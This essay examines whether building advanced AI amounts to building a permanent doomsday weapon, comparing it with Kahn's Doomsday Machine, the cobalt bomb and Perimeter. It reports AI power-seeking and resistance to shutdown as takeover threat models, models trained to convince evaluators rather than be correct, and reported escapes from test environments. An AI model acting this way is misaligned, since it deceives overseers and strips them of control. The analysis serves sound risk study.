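# Is advanced AI equivalent to a permanent doomsday weapon? The arguments for and against

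## The claim and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter or writing a program. Some people who build or study AI believe that a capable enough system could kill everyone or leave humanity with no say over its own future. A stronger claim is that building such a system would amount to building a permanent doomsday weapon, a device that could kill all or nearly all humans once it goes off, with a result nobody could ever reverse.

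### The basic terms

An advanced AI system here means one that matches or beats skilled people at most tasks that help in gaining influence, and can carry out long plans on its own. Many writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead, but they define it differently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, have in mind a system that reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, require superiority to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. That comes close to superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks. The difference matters because a system could be as good as a very able professional and still lack the power that the doomsday claim requires.

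Developers train today's leading AI systems rather than writing them line by line. Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, describes this as growing the systems and then shaping them. In ordinary software, by contrast, a programmer specifies what should happen under each condition, and Linch's example is a web page that opens a pop-up when the reader clicks the subscribe button. The leading AI models are neural networks, webs of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and training sets those strengths. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised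 chips. In post-training, developers refine the result, partly by rewarding outputs they like and penalising ones they dislike. They end up with a very large file of learned numbers, the model weights. The file contains no statement of what the system is for, and according to the report, developers cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave.

Training of this kind leaves room for misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals or behaves in ways that its makers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Sometimes the training signal does not accurately reflect what the developers want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. In other cases the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers taught an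 agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still find its way through the level, and a very capable system that failed like this would likewise use its abilities to pursue a goal nobody had asked for.

The last term is power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from shutdown because they help with almost any goal. A firm wants cash whatever it sells, and an AI with a long-range goal might have similar reasons to want computers and money and to avoid being shut down.

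### Four premises

The argument below is a reconstruction of the reasoning needed to support the doomsday-weapon claim. No known author has stated it in exactly this form.

1. People can reliably build an advanced AI system.
2. Such a system would have the power to end human life or wellbeing.
3. It would use that power, or someone would direct it to.
4. Nobody could undo the result.

If all four premises hold, building an advanced AI system is functionally equivalent to building a permanent doomsday weapon, meaning it would play the same causal role whatever its makers intended. Premise 2 includes "wellbeing" because many people who worry about AI also count outcomes other than extinction as doom, such as disempowerment, in which people may survive but can no longer steer their own future.

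The argument is a chain, so its conclusion can be no more probable than its weakest link, and will usually be less. In symbols:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3)

Someone who gives each link a probability of 80% arrives at about 41% for the whole chain, and someone who gives each link 50% arrives at about 6%. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has put serious estimates on a similar chain. The first premise should be considered separately because the doomsday claim is about what would happen if somebody built the system. A person can doubt that anyone will build one soon and still accept premise 2 and all the later ones.

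Published arguments are similar to this one but not identical. Linch argues in four steps that companies are building AIs better than humans at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks, that many of these AIs will pursue goals in the real world, that nobody can specify or verify those goals, and that this "can all end very badly". The word "can" makes Linch's conclusion weaker than premise 3, and no separate step covers permanence. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group he founded. He describes AGI as "a lethally dangerous technology" and places most of the danger in what he calls the first critical try. He gives the starkest form of premise 4, arguing that people can learn from failures with weak systems, but that a failure with a strong enough one would kill everyone who might have learned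 from it.

Yet even Yudkowsky thinks safe superintelligence is possible. He writes that people could probably build one in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He objects to the course that developers are on. The danger he describes comes from building AI wrongly, whereas a doomsday weapon is designed to kill and is lethal even when its builders get everything right. This difference is a recurring problem for the comparison.

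### Two routes through premise 3

A bomb needs a person, or a mechanism that a person built, to set it off. Under Premise 3, an advanced AI system could do its harm in two ways, which call for different remedies.

On the misalignment route, the system acts on goals of its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung lay out the usual argument that such a system would have a reason to dominate humanity if it could. Power and resources are useful for a very wide range of final goals, and an AI that dominated humanity could pursue whatever goal it had without interference. Philosophers call the first premise the instrumental convergence thesis, and they disagree about how much it supports. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concedes that the thesis drives much of the concern but argues that its leading defences establish nothing strong enough to support a prediction of takeover.

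Newcomers often object to an earlier step in the argument, saying that a machine has no wants. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says this was once his main argument, but that his old arguments have well-known replies. He remains too uncertain to press any particular view of the risk. One such reply, from Linch, is that the system only has to be very capable, aim at something slightly different from what people want, and act on that aim. It doesn't need to be conscious or hate anyone, just as a chess program attacks the opponent's king without having any feelings about it.

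On the misuse route, the system follows its instructions, and the danger comes from whoever gives them. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user deliberately instructing the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Premise 3 requires a broader sense, because the developer, or a government with power over the developer, could give the order. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have this broader sense in mind when they write that "plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power".

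They also point out that the two routes pull against each other. An operator can use a system for a planned atrocity only if the system reliably does what the operator wants, which is roughly what alignment means. For a single system, and ignoring cases of partial alignment, the chance of premise 3 therefore splits in two:

P(3) = P(misaligned) × P(takeover, if misaligned) + P(aligned) × P(misuse, if aligned)

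In a hypothetical case, a misaligned system would take over 50% of the time, and people would use an aligned one to cause a catastrophe 20% of the time. If alignment succeeds half the time, the total risk of catastrophe is 35%. The risk is still 23% if alignment succeeds 90% of the time, and 20% if it always succeeds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some methods could lower the risk of either takeover or misuse without raising the other, and they emphasize good governance as a way to reduce misuse.

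Some imagined catastrophes fit neither route. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort stories of AI-driven extinction by who intended the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. The first three are forms of misuse. In their story about states, rival governments program "red lines" into huge drone fleets, and one crossing sets off a series of counterattacks that leaders cannot call off without looking weak. In their story about institutions, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen and withholds the vaccine as leverage, but fails to reach a deal.

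Critch and Tsimerman's fifth kind of story has no attacker. Machines come to do nearly all the work and nearly all the buying, solar panels become more profitable than crops, and most of the remaining people starve. That would be as final as any war, but nothing in it clearly corresponds to a weapon. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the stories to answer people who ask "But how?" and attach no probabilities to them. The stories therefore help show what premise 3 covers, but not how likely any of it is.

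### Who says something close to this

The best-known public warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. It calls for the world to give "the risk of extinction from AI" the kind of priority it gives to pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 signers that day. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and then led AI research at Meta, had not signed. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, drew a parallel with nuclear weapons, saying that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists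 had before the atomic bomb existed. The signers agreed only on how much priority the risk deserves, which did not commit them to the view that an advanced AI system would kill everyone or that it resembled a weapon.

The subject reached a far larger public in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both companies, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the two of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that the companies' safety work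 could not withstand the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He argued that each company carries on because it expects a rival to move faster if it stops.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is ">10% within the next decade" and his admission that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger was talking about future systems; Nairobi Law Monthly reported that he described the risk from existing models as "low". Bengio and colleagues had concluded in February that current systems posed no immediate risk of a loss of control.

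Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, came nearest to premise 4. In a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". His forecast is conditional, and developers could in principle make alignment more robust before building superintelligence.

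The percentages are hard to use. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates ranging from 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, down to LeCun's view that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton, who says 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a figure is making a wild guess. The estimates also concern different events. Hubinger's is about extinction, while the 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger's number also covers a fixed ten years, so it includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in that time. It therefore does not directly measure how dangerous he thinks such a system would be once it existed, which is what the doomsday-weapon claim depends on.

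Critics suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon answered that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That rules out the most obvious motive in his own case, but it has no bearing on the companies' motives or on whether he is right.

Other critics reject the whole framing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* in The Intercept, argues that whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the harms AI already does. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. Both give good reason not to take insiders' word as proof, but even if their complaints are entirely fair, they don't make any of the four premises false.

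The next section covers what a doomsday weapon is, beginning with the Doomsday Machine that the strategist Herman Kahn imagined in 1960, and what would count as its equivalent. The four sections after that cover the premises in order: whether anyone could reliably build such a system (premise 1), whether it would have the power to end human life (premise 2), whether it would use that power (premise 3), and whether the result would be permanent (premise 4). The comparison could fail even if all four premises held, so the later sections compare AI with nuclear and biological weapons and cover whether anyone could wield it, whom it would deter, and what difference its benefits make, including to the case for stopping development.

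## What a doomsday weapon is, and what would count as its equivalent

The idea of a doomsday weapon comes from early Cold War nuclear strategy. No country is publicly known to have built one. Writers have applied the term to an imaginary machine, a bomb design, a Soviet launch system and nuclear arsenals. These differ enough that an AI system could closely resemble one and hardly resemble another.

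### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the Doomsday Machine in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. Air Force Magazine later printed an abridged version of the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014). Kahn asked readers to assume that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device "whose only function is to destroy all human life". The builders would protect it from attack, perhaps by putting it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. The computer would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States.

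The purpose was deterrence, preventing an act by threatening harm that the other side believes will follow. An ordinary threat of nuclear revenge is hard to believe, because revenge does the victim no good once the attack has happened. Kahn thought that a president who stopped to consider the situation might well decide against it (passage collected in Wohlstetter, 2010, *Herman Kahn*). The computer removes that decision, so if the Soviet leader ordered an attack, he and his whole population would die automatically, along with everyone else. The only technical exception Kahn mentioned was coding errors.

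Kahn also described two variants. The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine would deter lesser provocations as well as direct attacks. Its owners would keep its computer well informed about world affairs, publish a list of everything the Soviets must not do, and announce that the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn pointed out that the Soviets would rush to build a machine and publish a list of their own, and that each side's first rule would probably forbid the other's machine. With the Homicide Pact Machine, a nuclear attack would automatically lead to the destruction of both countries, but nobody would be trying to kill the rest of the world. It therefore falls short of a doomsday weapon, though Kahn thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form.

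Wohlstetter also gives Kahn's list of six desirable features in a deterrent. It should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does well on most of these. Nothing is more frightening than the death of everyone, and an automatic trigger makes the threat both inexorable and easy to believe. Kahn even thought the machine would minimise the chance of accidents and miscalculations. It fails on control, and for him that was enough to rule it out. (How an AI system would score on the same list is a question for the section on whether anyone could wield one.)

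Kahn had two objections about control. The first was that a failure of the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for a human to intervene. The second was that the machine would still not be controllable enough if leaders had a reliable manual trigger instead of a computer. He thought no government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the entire world. The first objection corresponds closely to the misalignment route through premise 3, and the second to the misuse route.

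In a longer extract in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, Kahn wrote that the machine would make deterrence more reliable but would also multiply the possible deaths by about ten, leaving one or two billion people as hostages. He expected the United States and its allies to prefer a weaker deterrent that would do less damage if it failed. In the abridged text he went further, writing that most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than buy a Doomsday Machine. Almost everyone he spoke to rejected it, except some scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence as effective as possible. He found their interest "disquieting".

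Kahn never proposed building the machine. According to the magazine's introduction, he invented it to dramatise the view, which he thought was nuts, that any nuclear war would be all-out, instant and unstoppable. His machine fits the definition of a doomsday weapon perfectly, but only because he stipulated that it would.

### Szilard's cobalt bomb

Ten years earlier, the physicist Leo Szilard had figured out how the explosive part of such a machine might work. On 26 February 1950, soon after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, Szilard and three other scientists discussed the weapon on NBC radio. The pamphlet of the broadcast, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), opens with a footnote quoting Albert Einstein, who said two weeks before the broadcast that the "annihilation of any life on earth" was becoming technically possible.

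Szilard explained that a hydrogen bomb releases large numbers of neutrons, and that most natural elements become radioactive when they absorb them. If the builders surround the bomb with a suitable element, the explosion turns that element into radioactive dust, which rises into the air and settles over the whole Earth during the following years. Szilard calculated that 50 tons of neutrons would be plenty to kill everybody, and that producing them would take about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen. In a note to the transcript in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950), he gave radioactive cobalt as an example of the dust.

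A cobalt atom weighs about 59 times as much as a neutron, so 50 tons of neutrons would make roughly 3,000 tons of cobalt radioactive. If the dust spread evenly, that would be about six grams per square kilometre of the Earth's surface. Szilard estimated that a person exposed to it would receive around 10,000 roentgens before the radioactivity died away. A dose of 1,000 roentgens is lethal if received all at once, though a slower dose has to be larger to kill. Radioactive cobalt loses half its strength in a little over five years, which gives it time to spread around the world and makes it very difficult to wait out in a shelter.

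Szilard also thought that a country losing a war could make itself invincible with such a weapon, by threatening to kill everyone unless its enemy stopped advancing. The chemist Harrison Brown asked whether any nation would really do such a thing. Szilard said he didn't know, but asked who would risk ignoring the threat. Kahn's computer would have resolved Brown's doubt, because it leaves nobody able to back down.

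The historian P. D. Smith writes that Szilard meant the cobalt bomb as a dramatic warning about the arms race. David Lilienthal, who had just stepped down as head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained about "oracles of annihilation" and a "new cult of doom". Szilard replied that Lilienthal had objected to the scientists' statements because they were frightening, without saying that they were untrue. He agreed that nobody should shout about a fire for no reason, but he opposed keeping a real fire secret. Critics of AI warnings make a complaint much like Lilienthal's, and Szilard's answer applies equally well if the danger from AI is real.

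James Arnold of the University of Chicago checked Szilard's calculation, and a newspaper reported his findings under the headline *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*. Arnold thought it might be possible to come close to killing everyone, after five or ten years of work and at a cost of at least $4 billion to $40 billion, but he doubted that the bomb would kill every last person. Szilard had assumed that the dust would spread uniformly, but real fallout spreads unevenly. In a 1957 test in Australia, British scientists also found that cobalt absorbed far fewer neutrons than they had predicted. A weapon that came close to killing everyone would still meet the definition, and the cobalt bomb falls short mainly because nobody has made one, as far as the public record shows.

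### Perimeter and the nuclear arsenals

The nearest real counterpart to Kahn's computer is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985, and Russia still has it. Smith recounts in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real* that Western satellites detected an early test launch, but analysts didn't understand its purpose until the Cold War was ending.

Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, described how it works. The system is normally off. In a crisis, a senior official can turn it on, and it then monitors ground tremors, radiation and air pressure. If the readings suggest that a nuclear weapon has hit the country, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff. If the link survives and no further signs of attack appear within perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down. If the link has failed, it gives launch authority to a few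 duty officers in a deep bunker. They can then fire command rockets, which fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

Accounts conflict on whether the last step, launching the missiles, was automatic. One Soviet general said in 1992 that it was, while another said that the leadership had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. In most later accounts, people make the final decision. Much of the early testimony comes from interviews that a Pentagon contractor, BDM, conducted with former Soviet officials. The National Security Archive first made BDM's study public in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

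On either account, Perimeter is not a doomsday weapon. It sends orders to missiles aimed at an enemy, not at humanity as a whole, so it is closer to Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine. The Soviet government also kept it secret, which makes little sense for a device meant to frighten an enemy. According to Yarynich, this is because Perimeter was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning would feel less pressure to launch at once, because he could turn the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if Moscow was destroyed.

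Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on US nuclear war plans around 1961 and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, takes a much broader view of what a doomsday weapon is. He argues in *Omnicide* that the United States and Russia "each have an actual Doomsday Machine", by which he means the entire system of warheads, computers, plans, institutions and trained people that could destroy civilisation in a crisis. Most of the deaths would come from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and destroys harvests around the world. He accepts that this would probably not kill everyone.

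Ellsberg's history of nuclear weapons also bears directly on AI, because if he is right about nuclear winter, two governments owned something very like a doomsday weapon for decades without knowing it. "We did not set out intentionally to acquire a doomsday capability", he writes. He believes that if the United States had carried out its war plans in the early 1960s, nearly everyone alive would have starved in the nuclear winter that followed. But the first papers on nuclear winter did not come out until 1983. As late as 1982, Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, told him that such weapons could not possibly kill more than a quarter of the world's people.

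### What makes something a weapon

In ordinary English, something is a weapon if it was made to do harm, like a sword in a display case, or if someone uses it to do harm, like a kitchen knife in an attack.

International law has no general definition of a weapon. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether their new weapons are lawful, but does not define the term. In 1948, a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, together with any future weapons that have comparable destructive effects. A weapon can meet this definition and still be far less destructive than a doomsday weapon. By Smith's figure, the bomb at Hiroshima killed some 200,000 people, and a weapon that killed everyone alive today would kill about 40,000 times as many. The 1948 definition also applies only to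 things that are already weapons, so it cannot settle whether an AI system that a company built to write software and answer questions is one.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 more explicitly bases its ban on what the material is for. It forbids states from keeping germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a vial that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory can be unlawful in an arsenal.

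By these standards, an advanced AI system would not usually be a weapon, let alone a doomsday weapon. People who make the comparison can accept this, because they claim that the two are functionally equivalent. Whether that claim holds depends on what a function is, which philosophers define in two main ways.

According to Ruth Millikan, a thing's function, in the sense of what it is for, depends on its history. The function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and that explains why hearts exist today. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but the sound played no part in their survival, so it is not their function. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, but fails to perform it. For tools, the relevant history normally includes what the maker intended.

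In his 1975 paper *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins defines a part's function by what it does in a larger system, regardless of its history or anyone's intentions. The heart's function in the circulation of blood is to pump, because its pumping helps to explain how blood gets around the body. The sound it makes also has a function if someone is explaining how a doctor diagnoses a faulty valve by listening.

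Ellsberg's view of the arsenals makes sense only on Cummins' account of function. Nobody built them to starve the world, but they could play that role in a war. The claim that AI is equivalent to a doomsday weapon has to rely on the same sense of function, because no developer intends to end human life and an unintended catastrophe would be just as complete.

Section 1 noted that a doomsday weapon is designed to kill, whereas AI is dangerous if people build it wrongly. Kahn's Doomsday Machine makes that contrast slightly less sharp. Its owners would build it to prevent a war, and it would succeed only if it never went off, so they would dread the catastrophe as much as any AI developer does. But the machine protects its owners only because it can kill everyone. An AI system that finds new drugs does not need to be able to kill anyone, and if its makers could remove that ability without weakening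 the rest of the system, they would lose nothing they wanted.

A well-known weakness of Cummins' account is that it assigns functions too easily. If we are explaining why a basement flooded, a pebble that blocked a pipe had the "function" of blocking it. Similarly, almost anything is equivalent to a doomsday weapon if the comparison is loose enough, so anyone who claims that advanced AI is equivalent to one has to say in what respect.

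### Four readings of "equivalent"

At least four different claims could be meant:

- Effect: the AI system could kill all or nearly all humans.
- Control: once the AI system had started to do so, nobody could stop it or limit the harm.
- Strategy: an owner could use the AI system as a threat, as Kahn's machine threatens an attacker.
- Decision: the reasons against building a Doomsday Machine are equally good reasons against building the AI system.

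Often only some of these apply to a given case. The table shows which ones apply in five cases, on the assumption that the AI systems in the last two have the power described in premise 2.

| Case | Effect | Control | Strategy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A button that kills everyone | Same | Same, after someone presses it | Same, if others believe the threat | Same |
| A stored lethal pathogen | Same, if it escapes | Same, after it escapes | Weak, unless the owner has a vaccine | Depends on its uses and the chance of a leak |
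| An asteroid deflector | Same, with a big enough asteroid | Different | Weak | Disputed |
| A switched-off misaligned AI | Same, if someone runs it | Same, after someone runs it | Only if the owner knows it is misaligned | Same for running it |
| An obedient AI owned by a murderer | Same | Different for the owner, same for everyone else | Stronger | Same for giving it to the murderer |

The button is Kahn's machine without the computer, and it is equivalent to a doomsday weapon on every reading. A device's purpose matters little to anyone in danger from it. Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects an ordinary doorbell to a lethal device. On Millikan's account, the button's purpose is still to announce visitors, but anyone who knew about the wiring would treat it exactly as they would treat a doomsday weapon.

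To develop a vaccine, a laboratory might keep a virus that would kill nearly everyone if it escaped. The virus has the same possible effect as the button, but whether anyone should keep it depends on how likely it is to escape, how much the research would help, and whether scientists could do the work with something safer. Many people would still say no, but they would need to consider those questions first, which nobody needs to do for the button.

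The asteroid deflector is the best counterexample to the effect reading. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that any technology able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. With a large enough asteroid, a deflector could kill nearly everyone, yet hardly anybody would call it a doomsday weapon. The asteroid might take years to arrive, and other countries would probably see it coming and could try to push it back. The device also protects against the same kind of catastrophe it could cause. Still, Sagan and Ostro thought the danger of misuse might be greater than the danger from natural impacts. Whether to build a deflector therefore depends on which of these two small probabilities is larger, and knowing that it could kill everyone is not enough to decide.

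A misaligned AI that nobody is running is a file of model weights, which does nothing on its own, like the virus in the freezer. The important difference from the button is that people have ordinary reasons to run the AI. A company runs an AI system because it is useful, and may believe it is safe, whereas people press a button they know to be lethal only if they want to kill or are carrying out a threat. An owner who thinks the system is harmless also can't use it as a deterrent, though one who knew what it would do could make the same threat as Szilard's losing country.

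The murderer's obedient AI reverses this pattern, because the problem is that its owner controls it perfectly. It may also be a more practical weapon than Kahn's machine, since its owner could threaten particular people and survive carrying out the threat. Millikan's question, what the AI is for, doesn't help much here, because its makers might have built it to run a hospital. The danger lies in the combination of the AI and its owner, which Cummins' approach handles naturally because it assigns functions to parts according to the system that contains them. Kahn's objection to giving a few individuals power over everyone applies in full, but it is an objection to letting the murderer own the AI. It becomes an objection to building the AI only if nobody can reliably keep it away from people like that.

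The two arguments for premise 3 support different kinds of equivalence. If the misalignment argument succeeds, it supports the effect and control readings but has little bearing on strategy. The misuse argument supports the effect and strategy readings, but the AI is out of control only from the victims' point of view. Someone who switches between the two arguments partway through a discussion can make AI seem to match the Doomsday Machine in every respect, though no single system would.

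Most people who make the comparison are interested in the decision reading, because they are arguing about what to build, but it is also the hardest reading to establish. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Kahn suggested a helpful standard. He thought the West might accept a military system that could kill a billion people if someone used it in a "totally irrational and unrealistic way", but only if no normal use, and no practically conceivable abnormal use, would do so. By that standard, it is enough to show that an AI system could kill everyone through an ordinary failure, such as an unnoticed training error or a theft, but not enough to show that it could do so in some imaginable circumstance. Premises 2 and 3 are therefore about more than bare possibility. Premise 4 matters too, although "permanent" can describe either the result or the danger, as the section on permanence discusses.

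Kahn was judging a device whose only benefit was deterrence and for which less destructive substitutes existed, so his standard doesn't account for other benefits that might be hard to get any other way. An AI system, for example, might cure diseases sooner than anything else could. Someone could accept Kahn's judgment of the Doomsday Machine and still think a large enough benefit was worth a small chance of catastrophe. Others would reply that no benefit justifies risking everyone's life without their consent, and a definition of "equivalent" can't resolve that disagreement.

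### Bostrom's black ball

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "black ball" fits the worry about AI better than Kahn's machine does. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. So far people have drawn many white and grey balls but no black ones, and they have no way to put a ball back.

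His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world has no dependable way to solve its most serious problems of global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would choose to cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

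Bostrom describes several ways an invention could be a black ball. It might make mass destruction easy for individuals, as it would if anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. It might tempt powerful states to use it, because whoever strikes first wins. It might encourage millions of people to do something slightly harmful, with ruinous combined effects. Or it might contain a danger that its inventors do not see. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists on the project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and did calculations that satisfied them it would not. If they had been wrong, the test would have caused a catastrophe that nobody intended.

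AI could be a black ball in any of these ways. Misalignment is a danger that the inventors fail to notice or fail to fix. Misuse by individuals corresponds to the easily made bomb, and misuse by states to the tempting first strike. Even Critch and Tsimerman's story of extinction without an attacker fits, as a disaster that results from many small decisions, because Bostrom's concept does not require a weapon.

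An invention that killed a sixth of humanity would be a black ball but would fall far short of a doomsday weapon, so evidence that AI is a black ball does not show that it is a doomsday weapon. Bostrom's lower threshold also makes the historical record more informative. If a past invention had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to observe it, but most people would have survived a disaster of the size Bostrom has in mind, and they would remember it. Since no invention has yet caused such a disaster, we have some evidence that black balls are rare, although Ellsberg would say that the world came very close to one during the Cuban missile crisis.

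The words "by default" matter most for what people should do. Kahn's machine, once triggered, would kill everyone under any government or laws, so he thought the only sensible policy was not to build it. A black ball destroys a civilisation that carries on as usual, but its inventors might survive if they could first arrange effective policing and international control. Bostrom admits that institutions strong enough to do this could bring serious dangers, including tyranny.

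## Whether such a system could reliably be built

Premise 1 is that people can reliably build an advanced AI system. "Reliably" could mean that anyone who follows the method with enough money and computer chips gets a system with the expected abilities. It could also mean that the system does what its builders intend. A bomb that explodes when its owners want it to, and never otherwise, is reliable in both senses. But an AI company could have a method that produces a very capable system every time and still be unable to make that system do what the company wants.

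The doomsday claim requires a method that works for building very capable AI. The AI must also obey its users if the danger is misuse, but not if the danger is misalignment, in which the system has goals nobody intended. Evidence that companies struggle to control their models therefore strengthens the misalignment argument and doesn't count against premise 1.

A recipe for capable AI wouldn't necessarily produce a catastrophe, though, whereas Kahn's machine would kill everyone every time it went off. If only one advanced AI system in ten turned out to be dangerously misaligned, a company that built one system would run a 10% risk. If ten companies each built one and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one misaligned system would be 65%. Companies that share a recipe probably share its flaws, which would bring that chance back towards 10%, but would also mean that if one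 system was misaligned, most of them were.

### How well the recipe has worked so far

The method for building today's AI systems works for more than one company. In July and August 2025, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new leading model within about a month. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated how long a task each model could complete. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the estimates as 109, 114 and 138 minutes, with margins of error that overlap heavily.

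These figures are time horizons, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty in human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in minutes.

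In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year, so if the trend continued, the best models of November 2027 would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

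The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. At the start of 2026, METR's set of 228 tasks included only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The new mix of tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible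 bias that remains untested.

Better tests would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over a million dollars.

Equal steps on METR's chart also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

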